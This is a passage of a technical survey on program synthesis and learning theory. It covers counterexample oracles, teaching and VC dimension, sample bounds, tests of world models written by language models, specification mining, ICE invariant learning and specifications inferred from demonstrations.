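The class used against positive-bounded counterexamples, the initial segments, has the same problem. Every number outside $S_i$ is larger than all the positive examples, so the oracle never returns a counterexample. A learner can still succeed without one by guessing the segment that ends at the largest number seen so far. The comparison between the two bounded oracles uses the same kinds of sets, so these classes don't appear to separate any of the oracles.

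The class containing the segments and $\mathbb{N}$ can be learned with arbitrary counterexamples but not with either bounded kind. Given arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first guesses $\mathbb{N}$. If the oracle returns no counterexample, $\mathbb{N}$ is correct. If it returns one, the target is a segment, and the learner can then guess the segment that ends at the largest example seen so far.

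Neither bounded oracle can settle this question. For a constant bound $B$, consider only $\mathbb{N}$ and the segments $S_i$ with $i \ge B$, which all contain every number below $B$. The oracle therefore never returns a counterexample to any guess. A positive-bounded oracle never returns one either, because numbers outside $S_i$ are larger than all the examples. In both cases the learner has only positive examples, which the earlier proof shows are not enough.

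This separation needs a stream that can repeat examples or pause at any time, as in Gold's definition and in Jain and Kinber's. Jha and Seshia instead assume that the oracle never repeats a positive example and returns nothing once it has used up a finite target. If the stream can't pause for any other reason, the learner knows at the first pause that the target is finite and that it has seen all of it. It could then guess $\mathbb{N}$ until the first pause, without needing any counterexamples.

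Positive-bounded counterexamples can do more than constant-bounded ones for a different class, which contains $\mathbb{N}$ and every set that lacks exactly one number. The positive-bounded learner guesses $\mathbb{N}$. If the target lacks 1,000, an example larger than 1,000 eventually appears, and the oracle can then return 1,000, which identifies the target. An oracle with a constant bound, such as $B$ = 500, never reveals a missing number above that bound. Positive examples alone are not enough either, because any finite set of them fits both $\mathbb{N}$ and infinitely many sets that lack one number.

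For indexed families, Jha and Seshia seem to be wrong to claim that constant-bounded counterexamples can also do something that positive-bounded ones can't. A learner that can ask about single numbers can use a positive-bounded oracle to imitate a constant-bounded one. While all the examples are below $B$, the learner stores them, which takes at most $B$ entries, and guesses exactly that set. Once an example of at least $B$ appears, the oracle can answer questions about every number below $B$. The learner tests these numbers one at a time while it stores new examples, and from then on it can work out every answer the constant-bounded oracle would have given.

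If the learner has unbounded memory, an oracle whose answers are limited by a constant bound $B$ adds nothing to the positive examples. The learner can assume that every number below $B$ it hasn't seen is outside the target, and use that assumption to work out the oracle's answers. It will be wrong at most $B$ times, and after each mistake it can restart from the stored stream.

### The surprising result for finite memory

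Jha and Seshia give an example of a class that only the positive-bounded oracle can handle. It contains two kinds of sets. Each infinite set contains all powers of 2 from some starting power upward, such as $\{4, 8, 16, \dots\}$. Each finite set is made up of one or more numbers of the form $3 \cdot 2^k$ and possibly some powers of 2.

As long as every example is a power of 2, the target may be infinite. A learner with finite memory can't store all the examples, so Jha and Seshia's learner keeps only the smallest. If 6 then appears, the target must be finite, and the learner needs the examples it discarded.

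To recover them, the learner asks about $\{9\}$, $\{27\}$, $\{81\}$ and so on, none of which can be in the target. A positive-bounded oracle refutes $\{9\}$ only if a larger positive example has already appeared. The first set it doesn't refute therefore gives an upper limit on the examples so far, and the learner tests each power of 2 below that limit.

The last step can go wrong. Suppose the target is $\{1, 2, 4, 6\}$ and all four numbers have appeared. The oracle doesn't refute $\{9\}$, so the limit is 9. It doesn't refute $\{8\}$ either, because no example is larger than 8, so the learner wrongly includes 8. Asking about $\{7\}$ as well would prevent this mistake. The oracle wouldn't refute that set, which would show that no example above 7 has appeared.

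A learner with arbitrary counterexamples can also test $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{4\}$, but it can't find the limit in the same way, because its oracle refutes $\{9\}$, $\{27\}$ and every later power of 3. Without a limit, the learner would keep testing forever.

However, this learner doesn't have to forget anything in the first place. If the target is finite, an arbitrary-counterexample oracle refutes every infinite guess immediately. The learner can keep all its examples until the oracle fails to refute an infinite guess. When that happens, the target must be infinite and only the smallest example matters. If it never happens, the target is finite and so is the list of stored examples. For the target $\{1, 2, 4, 6\}$, a run could look like this:

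| Example | Stored examples | Guess | Arbitrary counterexample | Positive-bounded counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4, 8, 16, … | 8 | none |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 8 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 8 | none |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | none | none |

Every guess in this run belongs to the class, unlike the sets $\{9\}$ and $\{8\}$ in Jha and Seshia's method. Their impossibility proof assumes that the learner has settled on an infinite set, then considers the case where the target is finite. It does not account for the fact that the oracle would already have refuted the infinite guess in that case.

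A theorem by Jain and Kinber shows that no other indexed family can rescue the claim. With arbitrary counterexamples, a learner with finite memory can identify every indexed family, provided that it can guess sets outside the family. Its guess is the union of the current candidate $L_j$, some earlier candidates that it knows to lie wholly inside the target, and a finite set of individual examples. At each step it does one of three things:

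- If the oracle refutes the guess, $L_j$ must be at fault. The learner discards it, stores the newest example and moves on to $L_{j+1}$.
- If the oracle returns nothing and $L_j$ contains the newest example, the learner keeps $L_j$.
- If the oracle returns nothing but $L_j$ lacks the newest example, the learner adds $L_j$ to the candidates it knows to be inside the target, stores the example and moves on to $L_{j+1}$.

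The learner never moves past the target in the list, so it changes candidates only finitely often. It can forget most examples because the earlier candidates in the union already contain them. Suppose the list is $\mathbb{N}, S_0, S_1, \dots$, the target is $S_2$ and the stream begins 2, 0, 1. The learner starts with $\mathbb{N}$, then guesses $\{0, 2\}$ after the first example, $\{0, 2\}$ again after the second and $\{0, 1, 2\}$ after the third. The set $\{0, 2\}$ is not in the family, but it lets the learner remember the 2.

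For indexed families, the results for both kinds of memory therefore reduce to a single order, if the learner can ask about sets outside the class and the stream can repeat or pause:

$$\text{constant-bounded} \;\subsetneq\; \text{positive-bounded} \;\subsetneq\; \text{arbitrary} = \text{minimal}.$$

Each name stands for the collection of indexed families that a learner can identify with that oracle. The equality, and the weakness of both bounded oracles, agree with Jha and Seshia's results. Their claims that neither of two collections contains the other do not hold. These tests concern the proofs in the 2015 version, but Jain and Kinber's theorem also applies to Jha and Seshia's 2017 journal version, because no indexed family could establish the finite-memory claim under these conditions.

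### Where restricted counterexamples do help

Outside indexed families, Jain and Kinber construct a class that, surprisingly, a finite-memory learner can identify with positive-bounded counterexamples but not with arbitrary ones. Some of its sets contain the outputs of a program whose number is the smallest output, and no single algorithm decides membership for all of these sets. The learner stores only this smallest number until a special marker appears in the stream. It then works out how large the earlier examples were from the oracle's failure to refute a set, and recovers the examples it did not store.

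The earlier method of testing an infinite guess doesn't work for this class, because the program's set of outputs may be finite and, for any given learner, the proof constructs a program that the learner fails to learn. The class is highly artificial, so it gives little reason to prefer restricted counterexamples in practice.

The timing of counterexamples is more likely to matter. In another of Jain and Kinber's classes, restated with ordinary numbers, the target contains all the even numbers and either all the odd numbers or only finitely many of them. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first guesses $\mathbb{N}$. If the oracle refutes this, the learner stores every odd number it sees from then on.

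A positive-bounded oracle can refute $\mathbb{N}$ only after an example larger than some missing odd number has appeared. By then, a learner with finite memory may have discarded odd numbers it needs. Jain and Kinber sketch a proof that positive-bounded counterexamples become as good as arbitrary ones for classes of infinite sets if the oracle also takes the newest example into account. They also report that with unbounded memory, the two are equally good for such classes even without this change.

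Delayed counterexamples cause a similar loss. A finite-memory learner can identify the class made of $\mathbb{N}$ and all finite sets when counterexamples arrive promptly, but not when they can arrive late. A learner with unbounded memory can go back to its old examples, so delays don't reduce what it can identify.

Finite-memory learners can do better with counterexamples than with a stream that labels every number. An example is again the class of sets that contain every even number and either all or finitely many odd numbers. With the labelled stream, the learner may see only positive labels for a long time and discard odd numbers because the target appears to be $\mathbb{N}$. With counterexamples, it can find out that its first guess is wrong before it discards them.

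Negative examples can be useless when they don't depend on the learner's guesses. Jain and Kinber describe a result by Shinohara for learners that receive at least $n$ negative examples, for some fixed $n$, but cannot influence which ones. If every set in the class leaves out at least $n$ numbers, such a learner can identify the class only if positive examples alone would have been enough.

Memory limits can also be stricter than in Jha and Seshia's model. Jain, Kinber and Stephan (2017) study learners that are finite automata, for classes in which a finite automaton can decide membership. If the memory can grow with the longest example seen so far, these learners can identify all such classes from positive examples and counterexamples.

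### No stopping signal and no time bound

A learner that converges in the limit may be unable to detect that it has converged. If the target is the initial segment $S_5$, the learner's guess is correct from the moment 5 appears. But the same examples could be the start of a stream for $S_6$, so they don't establish that the guess is final.

*Language identification in the limit* also defines two stronger standards. In *finite identification*, the learner has to announce after finitely many steps that its guess is correct. In *fixed-time identification*, its guess has to be correct after a number of steps specified in advance. The initial segments cannot be identified in either sense from positive examples alone. The stream for $S_5$ can begin with any number of zeros, so even for this one target no fixed number of steps is always enough.

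A verifier that answers correctness queries can show the learner when to stop, as in L\* and counterexample-guided synthesis. If the specification only requires every behaviour of the program to be in $L$, the learner can stop without finding $L$ itself.

A bounded oracle can't supply this signal. If the target is $S_{1000}$ and the oracle checks only numbers below 500, it finds no counterexample to the guess $\mathbb{N}$.

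## How many examples are needed

When the class is finite, a learner that rules out at least one candidate with every example always finishes, but the number of examples it needs depends on how the programs differ from one another and on who chooses the examples. For a class of a billion programs, the learner might need ten examples or nearly a billion.

### Teaching dimension

The most favourable case is a teacher who knows the target and picks the best possible examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call a sequence of labelled examples a *teaching sequence* for a concept $c$ if $c$ is the only member of the class that fits it. If $T(c)$ is the set of all teaching sequences for $c$, the *teaching dimension* of the class is

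$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathscr{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathscr{C}} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|.$$

In words, it is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the member that is hardest to teach. The sequence has to work for every learner that keeps only the candidates that fit the examples. Otherwise the teacher and the learner could agree on a code, such as "if I show you example 5, the target is number 5".

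The library {subtract one, AND} from the section on components has teaching dimension 1, because its three behaviours give three different outputs on 0110. Results by Goldman and Kearns give the values for some larger classes:

| Class | Members | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ANDs of some of 20 Boolean variables, negated or not | about 3.5 billion | 21 |
| Exclusive-ors of some of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 |
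| Boxes in a three-dimensional grid with 1,024 values per axis | about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 8 |
| The empty set and 20 one-element sets | 21 | 20 |

To teach a box in $d$ dimensions, the teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples. For each corner, the teacher adds $d$ negative examples, one just outside the box along each dimension. That makes $2 + 2d$ examples, however large the grid is.

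The last class is the smallest in the table, but it is almost as hard to teach as the first. If the target is the empty set, the teacher has to show that each of the 20 elements is outside it, because each example rules out only one candidate. No class of this size can need more examples, since one per wrong candidate is always enough. Goldman and Kearns also prove that when a class reaches this maximum, a single member is responsible. Here that member is the empty set, and removing it lowers the teaching dimension from 20 to 1.

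### VC dimension

A second measure is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which describes how flexible a class is. A class *shatters* a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, some member of the class fits the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The class made up of the empty set and the one-element sets has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single element, but it can't shatter a pair because no member contains two elements. The teaching dimension can therefore be much larger than the VC dimension. It can also be smaller, as in a class of eight concepts where each contains one example that belongs to no other, and the labels of three additional examples give the concept's number in binary. The class shatters those three, so its VC dimension is 3, but one example is enough to teach any member.

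For a class with at least two members, Goldman and Kearns prove bounds that combine to give

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathscr{C})}{\log_2 |\mathscr{C}|} \;\le\; \mathrm{TD}(\mathscr{C}) \;\le\; \mathrm{VC}(\mathscr{C}) + |\mathscr{C}| - 2^{\mathrm{VC}(\mathscr{C})} \;\le\; |\mathscr{C}| - 1.$$

The eight concepts meet the lower bound, and the class containing the empty set and the one-element sets meets both upper bounds. But the range between the bounds is too wide to be very useful in practice. For a million programs with VC dimension 10, it allows any teaching dimension from 1 to 998,986. Jha and Seshia accept that strong bounds require restrictions on the class. In 2015 they listed the teaching dimension of ordinary programs with loops and linear integer arithmetic as an open problem.

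### A lower bound that fails for verifiers

Jha and Seshia use the teaching dimension to bound the cost of synthesis from below. Their theorem covers complete specifications and learners that use any combination of witness, equivalence, subsumption and distinguishing-input queries. If $M_{\mathrm{OGIS}}(\mathscr{C})$ is the smallest number of examples that is enough for every target in the class, the theorem states that

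$$M_{\mathrm{OGIS}}(\mathscr{C}) \ge \mathrm{TD}(\mathscr{C}).$$

They also describe this as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples that counterexample-guided synthesis needs. They argue that the examples from a successful run identify the target, so those examples form a teaching sequence and their number can't be less than the teaching dimension.

We can test this on the class made up of the empty set and the sets $\{1\}, \{2\}, \dots, \{n\}$, whose teaching dimension is $n$. Suppose the learner proposes the empty set first. If the verifier accepts it, the learner finishes without seeing any examples. Otherwise the counterexample reveals the target, as it did for the secret string. The learner therefore needs at most one counterexample for any $n$, so the claimed bound fails whenever $n$ is at least 2.

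The proof does not account for the information a learner gains from a "yes" answer. When the verifier accepts the empty set, the learner has seen no examples, so all $n + 1$ candidates still fit. A witness query can also give information without providing an example. If the learner asks for a positive example and the oracle replies that none exists, the target must be the empty set.

The problem also arises with ordinary programs. Suppose the class contains "return 0" and, for every 32-bit number $k$, the program "if $x = k$ return 1, else return 0". To teach "return 0" from examples, the teacher has to show the output for all 4,294,967,296 inputs. A learner with a verifier can propose "return 0" and again needs at most one counterexample. A learner with only an input-output oracle has to try every input if the target is "return 0".

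The bound holds when the learner gets all its information about the target from labelled examples. Goldman and Kearns prove it for learners that use only membership queries. It also holds for the distinguishing-input method with an input-output oracle, which stops only when a single behaviour fits all the examples. The solver's report that no distinguishing input exists depends only on the library and the examples, so it adds no further information about the target.

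The test above concerns the 2015 version of the theorem, but it contradicts the claim itself, not just a step in the proof, so the 2017 journal version has the same problem unless it excludes correctness queries. Angluin's *Queries Revisited* (2001) surveys eight dimensions that researchers have used to count membership and equivalence queries, including an extended teaching dimension.

Even where the bound holds, the actual number of queries can be far higher, because a verifier doesn't choose its counterexamples to be informative. The class of one-element sets, without the empty set, has teaching dimension 1. But if the learner may propose only members of the class, a verifier that returns unhelpful counterexamples can force it to try nearly every set, as in Angluin's example of the secret string.

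### Finding the fewest examples is hard

Even someone who knows the target may be unable to work out the shortest teaching sequence. Finding it is as hard as the *set cover* problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. Set cover is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Jha and Seshia translate any set cover problem into a synthesis problem. Each element becomes a wrong candidate and each set becomes an example, which rules out exactly the candidates whose elements are in the set. Suppose the sets are $A = \{1, 2\}$, $B = \{2, 3\}$ and $C = \{3, 4\}$. The target can be the empty set, with these four wrong candidates:

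| Element | Wrong candidate | Examples that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{a\}$ | $a$ |
| 2 | $\{a, b\}$ | $a$ or $b$ |
| 3 | $\{b, c\}$ | $b$ or $c$ |
| 4 | $\{c\}$ | $c$ |

The smallest cover is $A$ and $C$, and the shortest teaching sequence is "$a$ is negative, $c$ is negative". A fast method for finding shortest teaching sequences would therefore also solve set cover.

Jha and Seshia prove that finding the smallest set of examples that identifies the target is NP-hard, which agrees with Goldman and Kearns's earlier result on teaching. They conclude that synthesis with the fewest queries is also NP-hard for any oracle that answers correctness queries. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because a learner that happens to propose the target first needs only one query.

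To get a nearly shortest sequence, the teacher can choose at each step the example that rules out the most remaining candidates. Goldman and Kearns note that the resulting sequence is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum length. But the teacher has to count the remaining candidates, which is impractical for a library with $10^{19}$ programs. Seshia notes that the distinguishing-input method also builds a set cover. It uses whatever input the solver finds, so the cover may be larger than necessary.

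### Learning a controller by binary search

Structure can reduce the number of examples needed even without a helpful teacher. Seshia illustrates this with a controller for a *hybrid system*, which switches between modes and follows different differential equations in each. The designer has to find the *guards*, the conditions under which the system may switch. *Synthesizing Switching Logic for Safety and Dwell-Time Requirements* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presented the method, which uses the structure hypothesis that every guard is a box.

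A numerical simulator labels each state by starting the system there in a given mode. The state is safe if the system stays within the safety limits until it can switch to another mode. The learner starts with guards that are boxes larger than they should be, then shrinks them. Because shrinking one guard can make states elsewhere unsafe, the learner repeats this until no guard changes.

Suppose the safe region is a box over three quantities, each with 1,024 possible values, and the learner starts with one safe point. It holds two quantities fixed and uses binary search to find the limits of the third. Finding both limits takes at most 19 labels, so finding the whole box takes at most 57, even though the grid has about 1.07 billion points.

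Without the known safe point, the learner could need about a billion labels to find the box, which might be a single grid point. Because the quantities are independent, the learner can search one axis at a time. *Learning and Logic for Formal Synthesis* (Caulfield, 2020) studies concepts made of independent components more generally and shows when knowing about the independence greatly reduces the number of examples needed.

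In Seshia's test, a gearbox has three gears, which work best at speeds of 10, 20 and 30. The efficiency in gear $i$ at speed $\omega$ is

$$\eta_i = 0.99\,e^{-(\omega - a_i)^2/64} + 0.01,$$

where $a_i$ is the best speed for that gear. At speeds of 5 or more, the efficiency must be at least 0.5, and the speed must never exceed 60. The method found that the system can switch into first gear at speeds from 0 to 16.70, into second from 13.29 to 26.70, and into third from 23.29 to 36.70. The formula gives an efficiency of 0.4999 in second gear at 13.29, just below the requirement, so the printed limit was probably rounded in the wrong direction.

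The method is sound and complete if the safe states form boxes on the grid and the simulator is always right. Suppose instead there are two quantities with values from 0 to 10, and a state is safe if at least one of them is 5 or less. Starting from (0, 0), the learner finds only safe states along both axes, so it outputs the whole grid, including the unsafe point (10, 10). Checking the far corner would reveal this mistake, but not a small unsafe region in the middle of a box.

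An inaccurate simulator is also dangerous because binary search never returns to the half it has discarded. If either condition is in doubt, Seshia requires a separate proof that the finished controller is safe.

### Learning from random examples

Often the learner has to use a random sample rather than chosen examples. It can then aim for a *probably approximately correct* answer, as in the sampling version of L\*. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, one of them is correct, and the learner outputs any candidate that fits $m$ random examples.

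A candidate that is wrong with probability more than $\varepsilon$ fits all $m$ examples with probability less than $(1 - \varepsilon)^m$. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore less than $N(1 - \varepsilon)^m$. This is at most $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is Chan and Cotterell's bound for equally probable candidates, solved for the sample size. For a million candidates, an error of at most 1% and 99% confidence, about 1,840 examples are enough. A billion candidates would need only about 690 more. For infinite classes, the VC dimension takes the place of $\ln N$, which is why the VC dimension matters more for random examples than for chosen ones.

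Whether learning takes fewer random examples than chosen ones depends on the class. The class containing the empty set and a million one-element sets has a teaching dimension of a million, but about 1,840 random examples are enough for an error of 1%. For the three-dimensional boxes, the formula gives about 4,400 random examples for the same error, while binary search finds the exact box with at most 57 labels.

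The guarantee puts no limit on how serious the remaining errors are. If a dangerous case has probability 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,840 examples misses it 83% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if the program's inputs in use come from the same distribution as the examples.

### Rare failures in world models written by language models

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tests what happens when that assumption fails. A language model writes a *world model*, a program that predicts how an action will change a system's state, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. The program passes the test if it correctly reproduces 40 runs with random actions.

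In the main experiment, a cart moves along a line. There is a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. If the program leaves out the wall, the planner expects to drive straight through. The chance that all 40 runs miss the wall is $(1 - r)^{40}$, where $r$ is the probability that a single run hits it:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it |
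|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

When the program lacked the wall, the planner drove the cart into it in every episode, at every wall position tested. With the wall at 8, the planner's average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct program. The wall came up only 1% of the time in the test, but the error in the program made the planner steer toward it.

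That program was handwritten. Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version write the programs, with the wall at 8. When the instructions mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were correct. When they didn't, the result depended on the sample. Of 40 separate samples, 20 contained no collision, and for all 20 of these the test accepted a program without a wall and the planner got stuck against the actual wall.

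When a sample did contain a collision, the models usually worked out the rule, writing it exactly in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and a similar pendulum. Some of the other programs added a barrier that didn't exist, but nothing in their samples contradicted it. In a two-dimensional version, where an object freezes when it enters a certain region, none of 156 attempts recovered the region, even though every sample included examples of it.

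Newer models may do better on the two-dimensional task. But if the wall is missing from the sample, even a better learner can only guess from prior knowledge or the instructions that it exists.

A stricter comparison doesn't help, because the program is exactly right everywhere except at the wall. Changing the tolerance from $10^{-9}$ to 0.3 made almost no difference to how often the test missed the wall. A second, independent sample of 40 runs reduces the chance of missing the wall at 8 from 63% to 40%. Reducing it below 1% would take about 400 runs in total, or about 1,900 if the wall is at 10.

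A counterexample is much more efficient here. The faulty planner hits the wall every time, so running it once on the real system would expose the error, if one collision is acceptable. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that marks the place where a prediction failed and rejects later plans that cross it. One collision was enough at all 11 settings on the cart and the pendulum. The method was less reliable in the two-dimensional version, where it failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting.

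## Learning the specification itself

The methods so far need a specification or an oracle that can supply the right answers, and often neither is available. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) explain that industrial requirements for control software tend to be phrases such as "better fuel-efficiency". Old software may have no written requirements, and only its original developers may understand it. Researchers therefore also use synthesis to learn specifications.

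What could show a learned specification to be wrong depends on its purpose:

| What is learned | Example | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that describes observed behaviour | The car never exceeds 155 mph | A run in which the car goes faster |
| An invariant that helps a proof | $x$ is a multiple of 3 each time the loop repeats | A failed check by the verifier |
| An environment assumption that helps a proof | The road is never steeper than 10% | A steeper road |
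| A goal inferred from demonstrations | Dry off before recharging | The person who gave the demonstrations |

A run can show that the system violates a requirement, but not that the requirement is undesirable, because that depends on what people want from the system.

### Requirements from simulations

Jin and colleagues study computer models of a controller together with the machine it controls. They write requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which describes how measured quantities change over time. For example, the formula

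$$\Box_{[0,10]}\,(\text{speed} < 100)$$

means that the speed stays below 100 mph throughout the first ten seconds. The box stands for "always", and a diamond, $\Diamond$, would mean "at some moment".

STL also measures how close a run comes to violating a formula. For this formula, the measure $\rho$ is the smallest value of $100 - \text{speed}(t)$ during the ten seconds. A run that peaks at 80 mph has $\rho = 20$, and one that peaks at 110 mph has $\rho = -10$. A negative value means the run violates the formula.

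The user supplies a template with unknown numbers, such as $\Box_{[0,\tau]}(\text{speed} < \pi)$, and the procedure fills them in:

1. Find values that make the requirement as strong as possible while every run so far still satisfies it.
2. Use a *falsifier*, which simulates the system on many inputs and searches for a run with negative $\rho$.
3. If the falsifier finds one, add it to the runs and go back to step 1. Otherwise output the requirement.

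Step 1 looks for the strongest requirement because a weaker one could be trivial, such as that a car can't go faster than light. This step is fast when increasing each unknown either always makes the template easier to satisfy or always makes it harder. Here a larger $\pi$ always makes it easier and a larger $\tau$ always makes it harder, so binary search works.

This is counterexample-guided synthesis with a falsifier in place of the verifier, so the final requirement has only survived a search.

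The first test used a model of a four-speed automatic transmission. In simulations, the model violated a proposed requirement to stay within 120 mph and 4,500 engine revolutions per minute (rpm). Mining found the limits it stays within, 155 mph and 4,858 rpm.

A second template described how quickly the car can reach 100 mph at a given engine speed. When the procedure minimized the time first, it found that the car needs at least 12.2 seconds. When it minimized the engine speed first, it found that the car can stay below about 3,280 rpm but then needs about 50 seconds. Both requirements are tight, so the user's priorities determine which one the procedure returns.

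The third template concerned the shortest time the car stays in second gear. The answer was 1.79 seconds with one falsifier, but about 0.1 seconds with another that searched a better-chosen set of inputs. The first requirement was therefore false, although its falsifier had run for over five hours. Gears make the search difficult because a car is either in second gear or not, so $\rho$ gives little indication of how close a run is to a violation.

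Jin and colleagues also tested an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, with more than 4,000 blocks. They first searched for the highest pressure after a change in fuel injection. The falsifier refuted the first seven candidates but couldn't refute the eighth. The search took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. They then mined how long the pressure takes to settle. The answer was almost the full length of the simulation, because in one run the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table.

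### Invariants from implications

Consider a program that needs a loop invariant:

`x = 0; while (x < 6) x = x + 3; assert x != 7`

Only the values from 0 to 8 matter here. An invariant that proves the assertion is a set of values that meets three conditions. It contains the starting value 0, it doesn't contain 7, and whenever it contains a value $x$ below 6, it also contains $x + 3$. Four sets qualify:

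- $\{0, 3, 6\}$, the multiples of 3
- $\{0, 3, 6, 8\}$
- $\{0, 3, 5, 6, 8\}$
- $\{0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8\}$, the numbers that don't leave remainder 1 when divided by 3

Suppose the learner proposes $\{0, 1, 2, 3, 6\}$. This set contains 0 and not 7, but it fails the third condition because it contains 2 and not 5. An oracle that can return only positive and negative examples has to label 2 as negative or 5 as positive, and it has no basis for either choice. A fixed rule doesn't help:

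| Step of the loop | If the oracle labels the first value negative | If the oracle labels the second value positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | No invariant remains | All four remain |
| 1 to 4 | All four remain | No invariant remains |
| 2 to 5 | The fourth invariant is lost | The first and second are lost |

Even in the last row, labelling 5 as positive makes the problem unsolvable if the learner's class contains the multiples of 3 but none of the other three invariants.

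Garg, Löding and colleagues (2014), in *ICE*, solve this by adding a third type of example. An *implication* is a pair $(x, y)$ which means that if the invariant contains $x$, it must also contain $y$. Given positive examples $E$, negative examples $C$ and implications $I$, the learner looks for a set $H$ such that

$$E \subseteq H, \qquad C \cap H = \emptyset, \qquad x \in H \Rightarrow y \in H \;\text{ for every } (x, y) \in I.$$

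The pair (2, 5) rules out only sets that contain 2 but not 5, and none of these is an invariant. The learner can still include both values, only 5, or neither.

The oracle could instead try to find out whether the program ever reaches the value 2, but Garg (2015) points out in *Learning-Based Inductive Invariant Synthesis* that this question is undecidable in general. The answers would also steer the learner towards the exact set of reachable values, which is often harder to describe than the simplest invariant.

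Each implication rules out the current candidate but no correct one, so the loop still terminates when the class is finite. Garg and colleagues use an infinite class, made up of logical combinations of inequalities such as $x - y \le 2$, so their learner starts with small formulas and gradually increases the formula size and the largest constant allowed.

The tool found a suitable invariant for all 34 test programs, in at most 14.2 seconds each. An earlier learner that used only positive and negative examples failed on eight of them, though its results depended heavily on which test runs it was given.

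*Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to implications with several conditions, which also lets it learn *contracts*. A contract consists of a *precondition*, the requirement a procedure's inputs must meet, and a *postcondition*, the guarantee about its result. *LimICE* (2026) adds a language model to the loop and keeps the same three types of counterexample.

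If the program can violate its assertion, no invariant will pass the verifier's checks, so a learned invariant can't hide the bug.

Environment assumptions, the subject of *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), don't have this protection. A verifier can prove that a car stops in time if the road is dry, but the proof doesn't show that the road will be dry.

### Goals from demonstrations

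A person can also show a robot what to do. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) infer a specification from such demonstrations, some of which may fail. They define a specification $\varphi$ as a set of acceptable runs, so it can depend on history, as in "if you have been in water, dry off before recharging".

Their model compares the demonstrations with random behaviour. Let $\tilde\varphi$ be the probability that random actions satisfy $\varphi$, and suppose that $k$ of $n$ demonstrations satisfy it, a fraction $\bar\varphi = k/n$. The model assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond this success rate. Successful runs are then more likely than under random actions by a factor of $\bar\varphi/\tilde\varphi$, and failed runs differ by a factor of $(1-\bar\varphi)/(1-\tilde\varphi)$. If all specifications are equally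 likely beforehand, the probability of $\varphi$ is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi}\right)^{n-k},$$

where a factor with exponent 0 counts as 1. For five demonstrations, this gives:

| Demonstrations that satisfy $\varphi$ | Random runs that satisfy $\varphi$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 32 |
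| 4 | 10% | 910 |
| 5 | 10% | 100,000 |

The specification in the first row permits everything, so it fits the demonstrations perfectly but explains nothing about them. The third row shows that one failed demonstration doesn't rule out a specification that is otherwise hard to satisfy by chance.

The formula gives a specification and its opposite the same weight. If the specification in the last row is replaced by its opposite, none of the demonstrations succeed and 90% of random runs do, but the weight is still 100,000. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator succeeds at least as often as random actions do, which rules out the opposite.

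The formula also favours very narrow specifications. One that permits only the five observed runs would get an extremely high weight, so the method relies on a concept class that excludes such specifications.

In the experiment, a robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. It starts with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. A person gives five demonstrations to teach it not to recharge while wet. Out of 930 candidates generated by a small grammar, the algorithm chose exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. The algorithm saved time by calculating $\tilde\varphi$ for only 172 candidates, since a specification that permits more runs without explaining more demonstrations can't be better.

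A new rule is easy to combine with an old one, because a robot has to satisfy both. Numerical rewards, the usual alternative, are less reliable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward for recharging and avoiding lava, but after they removed one charging tile, the route with the highest reward went through the lava.

This was a single small experiment, and its designers chose a grammar that contained the right answer. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) changed the probabilistic model to reflect that a demonstrator can't foresee chance events. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) extended the search to finite automata, a far larger class, but still requires a small set of predefined features, such as the tile colours.

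A goal can be wrong even when the learner assigns it high probability. If every demonstration avoids water for some unrelated reason, they can't show whether entering water is forbidden. To find out, the learner needs another demonstration or an answer from the demonstrator.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models can translate an English description into a formal specification, but the result may be too strict or too permissive. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if it is absent. They give four faulty specifications:

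- The precondition rejects sorted lists that contain duplicates.
- The precondition accepts unsorted lists.
- The postcondition rejects the correct answer −1.
- The postcondition accepts any position of the number, not just the first.

The first excludes inputs the program should handle, the second is too permissive, and the third makes a correct program fail. The fourth is also too permissive and would let a verifier approve an incorrect program.

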